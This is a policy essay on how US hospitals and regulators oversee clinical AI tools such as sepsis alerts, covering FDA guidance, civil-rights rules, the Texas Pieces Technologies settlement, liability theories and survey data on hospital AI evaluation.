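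The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, had made related requests for months. In a December 2025 letter, AHA (2025) told the FDA that existing device rules did not yet fully account for biased models, hallucinations (false statements from a model) and performance that drifts over time. In August 2026, AHA (2026) asked for standards for how vendors measure their devices after sale, with stricter requirements for riskier products.

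These requests are evidence against the idea that hospitals can do most of the checking themselves. If purchase reviews gave hospitals good control over vendors, hospitals would have less reason to ask the government to provide it. But they would also benefit from giving developers more responsibility, which would save hospitals work and possibly reduce their legal exposure. Their reasoning is sound for questions about how a company built and tested a model, but less convincing for how tired nurses respond to its output on a night shift, which the hospital can observe better.

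The association wants firm duties on vendors of higher-risk devices, but few barriers to simpler decision support that its members already find useful. The same August letter asked FDA to make its January leniency on single recommendations permanent.

Business groups worry more about badly designed rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful products and discourage investment. The chamber's members include health systems as well as device makers and AI companies.

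Over the coming year, FDA hopes to finalise its general guidance on AI devices, which has been a draft since January 2025, and to draft its advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Hospital committees reviewing generative tools now have to decide without either document.

### A civil-rights rule that binds hospitals

One federal rule already covers much more software than the FDA does, but it puts the duty to comply on the hospital. The Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools".

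The term "patient care decision tools" is broad and covers tools whether or not they are legally devices. It includes paper flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* adds formulas, calculators, and software that decides whether a treatment is necessary.

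A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of them use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This second duty would cover a sepsis model that uses age, but it may not cover a model that uses none of these traits, even though that model could still work badly for one group. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model, but the hospital might not have to check it for this problem.

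The rule's section on decision support tools was still in force in June 2026, when HHS last described its status. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi had struck down other parts of the rule because they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) lists the provisions the court removed, which do not include this section, and states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

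The rule gives hospitals a reason to question vendors, but a company that only sells software has no duty under it. If 500 hospitals use an alert that works badly for older patients, each has to make reasonable efforts to deal with the problem, while the company that could fix it once for everyone does not. Hospitals will also have less information after ONC's disclosure rule ends. A regulator that put the same duty on vendors would avoid much of the repeated work by hospitals.

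### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

State governments can act against AI vendors under ordinary consumer law. Texas did so in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries of hospital stays. The FDA includes software that summarizes patient data among its examples of what can fall outside the definition of a medical device, so a product like this may never get a federal safety review.

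At least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces Technologies' generative AI product. The company had recently announced that the product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, in breach of the state's deceptive trade practices law.

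The two sides settled without a trial. In late August 2024, they filed an agreement called an assurance of voluntary compliance in a state court, and Texas gave up its claims over the advertised figures in return (Holland & Knight, 2024). Paxton announced it in September as the first settlement of its kind.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. It said in a press release that the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive, and complained to HIPAA Journal that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though the company said the state could end it after one.

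Pieces must explain in its advertising what its accuracy measures mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company can instead have an outside auditor back up its claims. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

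No court decided what the true error rate was, and nobody has shown what the hospitals checked before they signed. But a hospital could hardly have tested the advertised rate in a purchase review. To be reasonably confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find none. At ten minutes each, that is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A hospital that read 1,000 summaries and found no severe error could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

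A committee could still have asked how a critical error differed from a severe one, since the two advertised rates are the same number written in different ways. It could also have asked who had looked for errors, and in how many summaries. Some hospitals may have asked and been satisfied with the answers, or bought the product for other reasons. Fierce Healthcare describes Pieces as backed by health systems, so some organisations in the field also had a financial reason to want it to succeed.

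The case therefore gives some support to both hospital review and regulation. Good questions from a buyer might have exposed a weak claim, but Texas could demand changes to the company's marketing that would benefit customers who had never asked such questions. Paxton also said that hospitals must both consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff.

This kind of enforcement is also much weaker against vendors that publish no accuracy figures. Texas acted on what Pieces had said about its product, not on harm to patients. Unless disclosure is compulsory, a cautious company could decide that it is safest to publish no figures.

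### Where regulators fall short

Even if FDA did its job perfectly, it would not cover many of the tools hospitals use, because scheduling models and much non-urgent decision support are not medical devices. Models that hospitals build for their own use fit poorly into rules written for companies. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

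For sepsis alerts, though, enforcement is a bigger problem than the law, since hospitals have used versions that FDA never reviewed. This is unfair to companies such as Prenosis and Bayesian Health, which paid for studies and went through review. FDA could set a deadline for every vendor of a sepsis alert to apply for review. This would be safer than immediately banning unreviewed alerts, because some may well be helping patients.

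Enforcement takes staff, and FDA's shortage of staff was one reason the Biden administration liked the idea of assurance labs. The workload is also growing. Lee and colleagues counted 950 AI devices in November 2024, and TechTarget put the total at over 1,200 by July 2025, an increase of roughly one a day. FDA can concentrate on products that could do the most harm, as the hospital association recommends. If clearances expired, vendors that wanted to keep selling would have to collect the evidence themselves, though FDA would still need staff to review it.

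Federal policy can also change quickly. The January guidance took effect without public comment, and the disclosure rule will end only two years after vendors first had to comply with it. Supporters of regulation can reply that Congress could put the main duties into a statute, which would be much harder for a new administration to remove. But Congress would have to agree on those duties, and in 2016 it loosened regulation instead.

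Products that change after clearance are harder to regulate. When a company applies to FDA, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis alert, the plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model every year as long as the retrained model still caught at least 80% of cases in a fixed set of test patients.

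Such plans work less well for generative AI. Many products use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company. An update to that model could change the product even if the product's vendor changed nothing. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that monitoring may therefore have to cover the foundation model as well as the device.

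An alert can also get worse when the software stays the same, as the University of Michigan found when the pandemic changed its mix of patients. A plan for updates would not detect this. FDA could require vendors to measure performance in several hospitals every few months and report any decline, but the hospitals hold the records that show which patients developed sepsis. The hospitals would have to agree to share those records, and somebody would have to pay for the work.

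## The case for relying on competition and liability

A regulator or testing lab stands between a vendor and its customers, so whoever controls it has power over the market. HHS leaders since 2025, along with some investors and Republican lawmakers, have argued that the Biden administration was about to give this power to the wrong people. They would rather let hospitals choose freely among many vendors, so that bad products lose sales.

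### The objection to private gatekeepers

In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety and accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing" for letting large technology companies and hospital systems judge the products of start-ups that might compete with them. They said HHS would not treat any private group as an unofficial regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance labs.

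Republican lawmakers had raised the same concern in a June 2024 letter to FDA. They objected that CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google and large health systems that were developing their own AI businesses (HIStalk, *Healthcare AI News 6/19/24*, 2024). Fierce Healthcare reports that the lawmakers supported FDA's objectives but warned the agency against handing its work to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Later that year, four Republicans wrote to the head of ONC to object to labs that would charge fees and be made up of "companies that compete" (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

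Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Politico that several of the organisations expected to review products also ran programmes to develop AI companies (Reader, 2024). A university could be testing a sepsis alert that competes with one it partly owns. The university could fail the rival unfairly, or spend eight months on the test while its own product won customers.

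Even an impartial test can favour large companies, because it costs about the same however many customers a vendor has. If a test costs $200,000, a vendor with 500 hospitals as customers pays $400 per hospital, while a start-up with five pays $40,000 per hospital. Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar argument about compulsory disclosure, which it calls "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups, partly because companies can face penalties for getting the information wrong (Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025)).

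Delay can also harm patients. Coleman (2024), in *Healthcare AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Paragon, counts the injuries that occur because a better product reached the market late. If an alert could save 100 lives a year, a six-month delay for review means about 50 more deaths, and nobody will know which patients the alert would have saved. In a December 2025 interview, O'Neill argued that some companies avoid FDA by selling their products as consumer tools and sort out the regulation later, according to a summary in Discoveries in Health Policy, *Republican Health leader Joe Grogan Interviews Deputy Secretary of HHS on AI* (2025).

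Rules may also lead vendors to make their products less useful. In its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a sepsis alert that could warn of a 20 to 30% chance of sepsis within 24 hours and recommend antibiotics. To keep the software from counting as a medical device, its developer might offer an unranked list of options instead. Regulating software because it gives specific advice does have this drawback, but sepsis is an odd example. FDA treats urgent alerts as devices anyway, so removing the recommendation would make the alert worse without exempting it.

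### How CHAI answered

CHAI's main answer was that nobody had to take part. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told members in October 2025 that it had "no regulatory mission or role", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Anderson had earlier invited start-ups that wanted a say in the standards to join, and CHAI promised to charge smaller members less. By late 2025 about 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, and each company had only one seat in a working group (Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). But the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors.

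A voluntary test can still work as a barrier if hospitals refuse to buy without it. O'Neill told Politico that industry officials had said start-ups felt they had to join CHAI. But CHAI's first testing service had opened with no models to test, so it seems unlikely to have shut anyone out. The critics were describing a plausible risk more than something that had happened. Yoo also had a financial interest in the outcome, since she has invested in several health AI companies, including Ambience and Hippocratic AI (a16z's *Julie Yoo*).

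Independent testing can also help start-ups, which lack an established vendor's reputation, persuade hospitals that their products work. Obermeyer (2025) told Congress in written testimony that public benchmarks drive competition, and that FDA could help smaller companies by judging models on how well they predict outcomes in new data. A public body or a lab with no products of its own could run such a test, which would answer much of the objection to CHAI.

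### What competition needs in order to work

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert that fires constantly and rarely finds sepsis. The nurses complain, the hospital cancels, and the vendor loses the income. Other hospitals hear about it and buy from someone else. Nobody has had to write a rule, and the vendor has a strong reason to improve. This works if three things are true:

- Buyers can tell good products from bad ones.
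- They can switch to another product.
- They bear the cost when a product does harm.

Hospital staff notice false alarms much more readily than missed cases, so a vendor competing for satisfied customers may raise the score needed to trigger an alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. HHS has also heard that buyers struggle to judge quality. In December 2025 it asked the public how to speed up the use of clinical AI, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) drew 7,330 comments. HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), the transcript of an event on the responses, lists better ways to evaluate and compare tools among the three main things people wanted.

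Defenders of competition can answer that hospitals could get this information from public benchmarks, trial periods and other customers. O'Neill told Politico that the administration supported transparency to help buyers make better-informed decisions. That position is right in principle, but ONC's repeal of its disclosure rule fits poorly with it.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a buyer's market in which many developers compete for contracts with health systems. A hospital can use that competition when it buys a separate sepsis alert. It has much less freedom to switch if the alert comes with its record system, although it may be able to turn that alert off and add a rival's.

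The condition about harm is the hardest to meet, because patients bear most of the harm. A hospital may save money by buying a poor alert, but the people who die of undetected sepsis had no part in the purchase. Competition gives a vendor a reason to please the hospital, but the hospital needs some other reason to care enough about missed cases. O'Neill and Makary's article does not mention lawsuits, but the economic argument is incomplete without them or something similar.

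### How liability is meant to fill the gap

If an injured patient can make the vendor or the hospital pay, the harm becomes a business cost. Suppose a fault in an alert causes ten avoidable deaths a year across all the hospitals that use it, and each family is entitled to $1 million. A vendor that had to pay all ten families would owe $10 million a year, so it would save money by spending $3 million a year to prevent the deaths. If only one family in ten wins, the vendor expects to pay $1 million a year and would save money by leaving the fault alone.

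Liability has advantages over advance review. It applies whether or not a tool is a medical device, it costs a start-up nothing before anyone is hurt, and it lets the company find the cheapest way to make its product safer. Insurance can add pressure earlier, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to examine a product before covering it. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already taken out malpractice insurance, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026).

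All of this depends on patients being able to win when they should.

### Who could be sued over a missed case of sepsis

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, uses an invented case to teach clinicians about this problem in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital uses an alert called VitalSign, which checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and warns the nurse if the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Nurses previously screened patients at the start of each shift, using their own observation and a simpler, less accurate calculator.

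Mr Park is recovering from surgery, and his health conditions and the operation have made some of his vital signs unusual. He develops sepsis, but VitalSign gives no alert. By the time his nurse, Ms Dee, notices that he is getting worse and calls a doctor, he is severely ill, and he dies despite proper treatment.

His family would have to show that the person or company they sued owed him a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused his death by doing so.

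| Who | Legal theory | What the family would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Dee | Malpractice | A competent nurse would have watched him more closely, and earlier treatment would probably have saved him |
| Hospital, as her employer | Responsibility for an employee's negligence | The whole case against Ms Dee, and that she was doing her job at the time |
| Hospital, for its own decisions | Negligence | It introduced, explained or maintained the alert carelessly, and this delayed his treatment |
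| Vendor | Defective product or negligence | The alert had a specific defect, a safer design was feasible, the harm was foreseeable, and the defect caused his death |

**The nurse.** Ms Dee could reply that she relied on a tool her hospital had told her to use, and that it was more accurate than the old calculator. The family would have to show that this reliance was unreasonable for a patient like Mr Park, which is difficult if nobody had told her that the alert worked less well after surgery. She couldn't defend herself just by showing that most nurses would have done the same, at least in courts that follow the 2024 *Restatement* of malpractice law, an influential summary by legal scholars. Those courts would judge her by what competent professionals would do, even if common practice is worse.

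A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence at work. *The law code of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence* explains that if the doctor is an independent contractor, the family may have to show that the hospital led patients to believe the doctor was acting on its behalf. In this case, the family may have a stronger claim over the hospital's own decisions. If managers told nurses to stop their start-of-shift screening without checking how the alert performed after surgery, the family could argue that the managers removed a safeguard that might have saved the patient.

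To win a claim against the vendor, the family would have to show more than a wrong result. Suppose VitalSign put Mr Park's risk at 20%, below the 25% that triggers an alert. If its scores are accurate, one in five patients with that score will develop sepsis without setting off an alert, even though the software is working as designed. The vendor could also blame the hospital for the 25% trigger, if the hospital chose it. To prove a defect, the family would probably need experts to examine the model and its training data, and the vendor may be the only one with access to them.

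Even then the vendor could argue that the old calculator would have missed Mr Park too, so its software left him no worse off. Courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, and federal law blocks some state lawsuits over devices that FDA has reviewed.

### What courts have decided

Few court decisions address liability for clinical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 had nothing to do with health care, and very few concerned AI specifically. Mello and Guha call the signals from this case law "somewhat faint". They expect patients to struggle to bring claims against developers, let alone win them, until the law adapts.

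The closest case to Mr Park's is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which Alabama's supreme court decided in 2023. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, because the developer's licence left final decisions to the doctors and state law did not count the company as a healthcare provider. The doctors also owned the clinic that had licensed the program, according to FindLaw, so the case put pressure on the buyer and very little on the developer.

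Vendors do not always escape liability. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen in drug-ordering software had led doctors to believe, wrongly, that they had scheduled medication. A flaw on a screen is much easier to identify than one inside a model. More recently, a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot app as a product, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes this as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software that way. That would help patients, but they would still have to prove the defect.

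For now, doctors seem likely to take much of the blame. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that in two simulated trials, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% and 78.7% of the time when AI had flagged a problem on a scan and the radiologist had not. They did so less often when the AI had also found no problem, or when they learned the AI's error rate. Nobody has shown that the same holds for sepsis. If it does, jurors would be more forgiving of Ms Dee because the alert was silent, and the family would have to rely more on claims against the hospital and the vendor. The vendor could then face little legal pressure over the cases its alert misses, which are also the ones hospitals find hardest to see.

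In November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended and to make AI companies carry enough liability insurance. Hospitals would be responsible for errors by products that they required doctors to use (Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). These changes would benefit doctors, but they would also strengthen the case for liability, because the cost of errors would fall on those who build and choose the software. However, a fully protected doctor would have less reason to question a doubtful result.

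### Does careful review protect the hospital?

A hospital that tests its tools should injure fewer patients, which is the surest way to avoid being sued. Its test records can also help show that it took reasonable care. A hospital that did no testing might argue that few others did either, but that defence is weaker if courts ask what competent hospitals should do.

The same records can help the other side. Suppose the silent trial had found that VitalSign caught 80% of sepsis cases overall but only 55% after surgery. If the hospital kept the old screening on its surgical wards and warned the nurses, the trial would be good evidence that it had been careful. If it switched the alert on everywhere and told nobody, Mr Park's family could use the trial to prove that the hospital knew about the danger. Review therefore probably lowers a hospital's legal risk if the hospital acts on the findings,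 and raises it if the hospital ignores a fault it found. There are too few decided cases to test this.

Refusing a tool also carries some risk. Mello and Guha note that courts could eventually treat failure to adopt useful technology as harmful, so a hospital that turns down a good sepsis alert should record its reasons.

A cautious lawyer might still advise a hospital not to measure how well an alert performs in patient groups for which it has no plan to fix problems. That would be bad for patients, and lawmakers could discourage it by giving liability protection to hospitals that test their tools and act on the results. In January 2024 Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and doctor, asked FDA whether it would support a similar protection for doctors who use AI devices under continued safety monitoring (Akin's *Congressman Murphy (R-N.C.) Sends Letter to FDA Regarding Plans for AI Regulation*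 (2024)). But unless patients could still sue the vendor successfully, protecting hospitals would leave some patients with nobody to compensate them.

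## What hospital purchase reviews actually check

Hospital review and competition both depend on buyers finding out whether a tool works. The best national evidence on whether buyers do this comes from the American Hospital Association's (AHA) yearly survey of hospital information technology, which ONC funds. It has included questions about predictive AI since 2023. The answers suggest that most hospitals test at least some of their tools, but there is little information in them about what hospitals do when a tool performs badly.

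### The hospital survey

AHA writes to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks for a reply from the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. According to Chang and colleagues' analysis for ONC, 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals replied in 2023, a response rate of 58%. In 2024 the number fell to 2,253, or 51%.

ONC gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that seldom reply, judged by size, ownership, region and similar traits. This helps, but two rural hospitals of the same size can differ greatly in how carefully they check AI, and the more careful one may be more likely to return the form. If, for example, 71% of the hospitals that replied test most of their models but only 50% of those that didn't reply do, the true national figure would be about 61%.

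The person answering also often runs the department that the questions are about. According to MedTech Dive, researchers who used the 2023 answers warned that hospitals may have overstated how much they evaluate AI, given excitement about the technology and concern about bias.

Each hospital that uses predictive models reports whether all, most, some, few or none of them have been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", or answers "don't know". It answers separately for accuracy, bias, and evaluation or monitoring after the model goes into use. The form gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and equal false-positive rates across groups of patients as an example of bias.

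The table below shows how hospitals that used predictive AI in their record systems answered in 2024. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the others, so rounding affects it.

| Type of evaluation | Most or all models | Some or few models | Don't know | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| After the model goes into use | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

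Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after they went into use.

Very few hospitals reported evaluating none of their models, but many answered "don't know." ONC kept those replies in the total, which lowers these percentages as much as counting them as "no" would. Without them, the share evaluating at least some models for accuracy would have been about 96% instead of 82%, and the share testing most or all models for bias would have been about 72% instead of 57%.

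ONC's choice seems better, because a hospital is poorly placed to act on a bad result if the person who knows most about its IT cannot say whether anyone has tested its AI. Some of these hospitals probably do test their models, perhaps in a department that doesn't report to the IT office.

### Why two analyses seem to disagree

An earlier, much-quoted study found less testing. In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues reported in Health Affairs that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias (described in McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Readers who compare that 44% with ONC's 74% might conclude that bias testing had spread enormously in a year.

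Most of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. Nong's team used the 2023 answers to the AHA survey, which ONC has also analysed:

| | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |

Nong's figures almost certainly describe hospitals that tested most or all of their models, because they are very close to ONC's 2023 figures for those hospitals and far from its figures for hospitals that tested at least some. The small gap on accuracy, 61% versus 63%, probably comes from details such as how each team treated missing answers.

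MedTech Dive quotes the researchers as concerned that 56% of hospitals "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias". But by ONC's count, about half of those hospitals had evaluated some or a few of their models. Only about 27% of all hospitals had evaluated none or didn't know.

Compared like for like, the share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while the share testing most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Some of the rise could be due to differences in which hospitals replied each year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, another analysis of the two surveys, had usable answers from 2,562 hospitals, but only about 1,500 of them appeared in both years.

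Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) report slightly lower figures from the 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which also included hospitals whose predictive models ran only outside the record system. They found that 66% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% evaluated them for bias, and 53% evaluated them after they went into use. They also found that 47% did all three for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three for even most of their models.

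The 47% is probably the most useful figure in the survey. A hospital that tests a sepsis alert for accuracy but never checks it again would miss a decline like the one at the University of Michigan in 2020. However, each hospital decides for itself what counts as an evaluation.

### What "evaluated" can mean

Mass General Brigham's six-month silent trial and one analyst's afternoon of running a model on 200 old records both count as evaluations for accuracy. The form has no question about the result, so a hospital would give the same answer whether a sepsis alert caught 85% of cases or 30%.

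The answers also show how many models a hospital tested, but not how important those models are. A hospital with 40 models could test 21 of them, leave out the sepsis alert, and truthfully answer "most". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. Those priorities are sensible if time is short, but the headline percentages don't show whether a particular hospital followed them.

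Because of the words "or health system," a hospital can also report testing done elsewhere in its system. About 70% of hospitals belong to a multi-hospital system. If a system of 20 hospitals tests an alert at its main teaching hospital, all 20 can report that they have evaluated it, including a small one where nurses record vital signs half as often. Large hospitals and members of systems report more testing than small independent ones, and some of that difference may come from several hospitals reporting the same test.

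The answers also don't show when the testing happened. A hospital that switched on an alert in 2019 and first tested it in 2023 could still count as having evaluated it, although the Association of Health Care Journalists describes the survey as measuring whether hospitals test AI before they deploy it. The survey is therefore only a rough guide to purchase reviews, which are supposed to happen before anyone relies on the tool.

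A smaller survey of 25 health system executives did ask about the period before deployment, and 92% reported evaluating other companies' AI tools at that stage. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research company KLAS conducted the interviews. Evaluation methods varied widely, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor and required a manager to approve the results, while others ran a limited pilot.

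Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* reports that only 44% of the executives' organisations had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing tools. At least 48% must therefore have evaluated tools without one. A pilot on a working ward can be a good way to find out whether nurses like an alert, but it is a poor way to count missed cases unless someone also checks the patients who never triggered the alert.

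### The newer surveys

The AHA ran the survey again from April to October 2025, and 55% of hospitals replied. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81% of hospitals now used some kind of AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI.

These results are hard to compare with earlier years. The share of hospitals using predictive AI inside their record system was 57%, compared with 71% in ONC's analysis of the year before, but hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much software in a year. The 2025 form asked separately about AI inside and outside the record system, and added an answer for hospitals that planned to adopt it within a year. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas ONC had left those replies out. If changes in wording and counting can shift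 the results of a simple question about use this much, small changes in the answers about evaluation deserve little weight.

Richwine and colleagues' paper covers which tools hospitals use and where they come from, but not how hospitals evaluate them, although the survey form did collect that information. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has the same three questions about predictive models, a parallel set for generative AI, and a question about the share of tools for which the hospital has information on development, testing and intended use.

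Answers to that last question could help settle the argument over ONC's disclosure rule. Hospitals answered it in 2025, while the rule was in force, and the American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) repeats it. If AHA asks it again in 2027 and the share of hospitals that report having information falls, that would be good evidence that vendors had been giving hospitals information they would not otherwise have had.

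The 2026 form adds agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, and a question on whether the hospital routinely uses an algorithm to detect sepsis early. Researchers could use the answers to compare testing at hospitals with and without a sepsis alert, but not to see whether hospitals had tested the alert itself. Neither year's form has a question about how many tools a hospital refused, restricted or withdrew.

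### Inside the review

Documents and case reports give a better idea of what a committee discusses. In *Survey Results*, Rojas and Lemak collected the AI intake forms of 16 health systems and compared the areas they covered. The forms applied to both in-house and vendor tools. An intake form is good evidence of what a committee wants to know, but it may not show which answers would lead the committee to reject a tool. Decisions that health systems have described are more useful for that.

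A vendor has clearly lost business over **security and privacy**. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe when the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. The committee dropped the vendor, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Losing a customer of that size gives a company a strong reason to change its terms. But the problem was how the company would use the data, not whether its notes were accurate.

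**Cost and return** can also decide a review. *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Montefiore, a New York health system, approves a tool only if it will reach a set number of patient encounters, raise productivity by a measurable amount, or meet a particular target for cost or volume. None of these thresholds measures accuracy. The committee includes clinicians and nurses, who may well check accuracy separately, but it could still reject an accurate tool that serves few patients and approve a mediocre one that serves many.

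Montefiore has at least set a standard that a tool can fail, and it holds its team accountable for the results after launch. A hospital could do the same for safety. For example, it could reject any sepsis alert that catches fewer than 75% of the cases in the hospital's own records, or whose warnings are false more than 90% of the time.

**Workflow and fairness** concerns changed how the University of California, San Francisco handled patients likely to miss appointments. Its record system included a tool that predicted who would miss an appointment and double-booked their slots, so if both patients turned up, each would get less time with the clinician. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that clinicians were worried because the model used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. Instead of double-booking, the health system chose to help people attend by offering flexible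 appointment times, video visits, and help with transport or childcare.

An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, because the model could have predicted missed appointments well and still directed the shortest visits to patients who already found it hardest to get care. Somebody had to ask what the clinic would do with the predictions. The example also shows why a committee should review scheduling tools as well as clinical ones.

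The next table puts these cases beside the national figures, which exist for only three of the subjects.

| Subject | How often hospitals check it | Example of its effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | No figure in the AHA survey | CommonSpirit dropped a scribe vendor |
| Integration with the record system | No figure in the AHA survey | McLeod Health compared scribe vendors on it |
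| Price and return | No figure in the AHA survey | Montefiore turns down tools that miss its targets |
| Workflow | No figure in the AHA survey | The University of California, San Francisco, stopped short of double-booking patients |
| Accuracy | 71% for most or all predictive models | The survey does not cover decisions |
| Performance in subgroups | 57% for most or all predictive models | The survey does not cover decisions |
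| Monitoring | 58% for most or all predictive models | The survey does not cover decisions |

Hospitals report a lot of testing for accuracy, but the decisions they describe in public are mainly about data, money and how staff would use the tool. They may simply be less willing to publicize accuracy problems. A dispute over patient data is easy to explain, whereas announcing that a named product missed half its cases risks a legal fight with the vendor. The handful of public cases is also too small to show what usually happens.

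### Who decides, and on what evidence

Almost every hospital named someone responsible for evaluating AI. In ONC's analysis of the 2024 answers, only 3% chose "none of the above". Besides the AI committees and department heads mentioned earlier, 56% named a clinical decision support committee or another committee not specific to AI, 55% a senior executive, and 41% IT staff. A quarter named four of the five kinds of evaluator on the form, and 13% named all five.

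Dividing evaluation among several parties can be sensible, because a pharmacist and a security engineer will notice different faults. It can also mean that each party assumes another has checked the model's accuracy. Fifteen percent of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and no more than 3% had nobody accountable for evaluating AI, so at least 12% had named someone accountable but still didn't know.

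According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, only 41% of health system finance chiefs surveyed in 2024 said they had any kind of AI governance process, rising to 70% in the second quarter of 2025. ONC's 2024 analysis found a higher share that year, with 66% of hospitals naming a dedicated AI committee or task force. The two surveys covered different groups. ONC included only hospitals that used predictive AI and counted each hospital separately, so a single committee at a 30-hospital system could appear 30 times.

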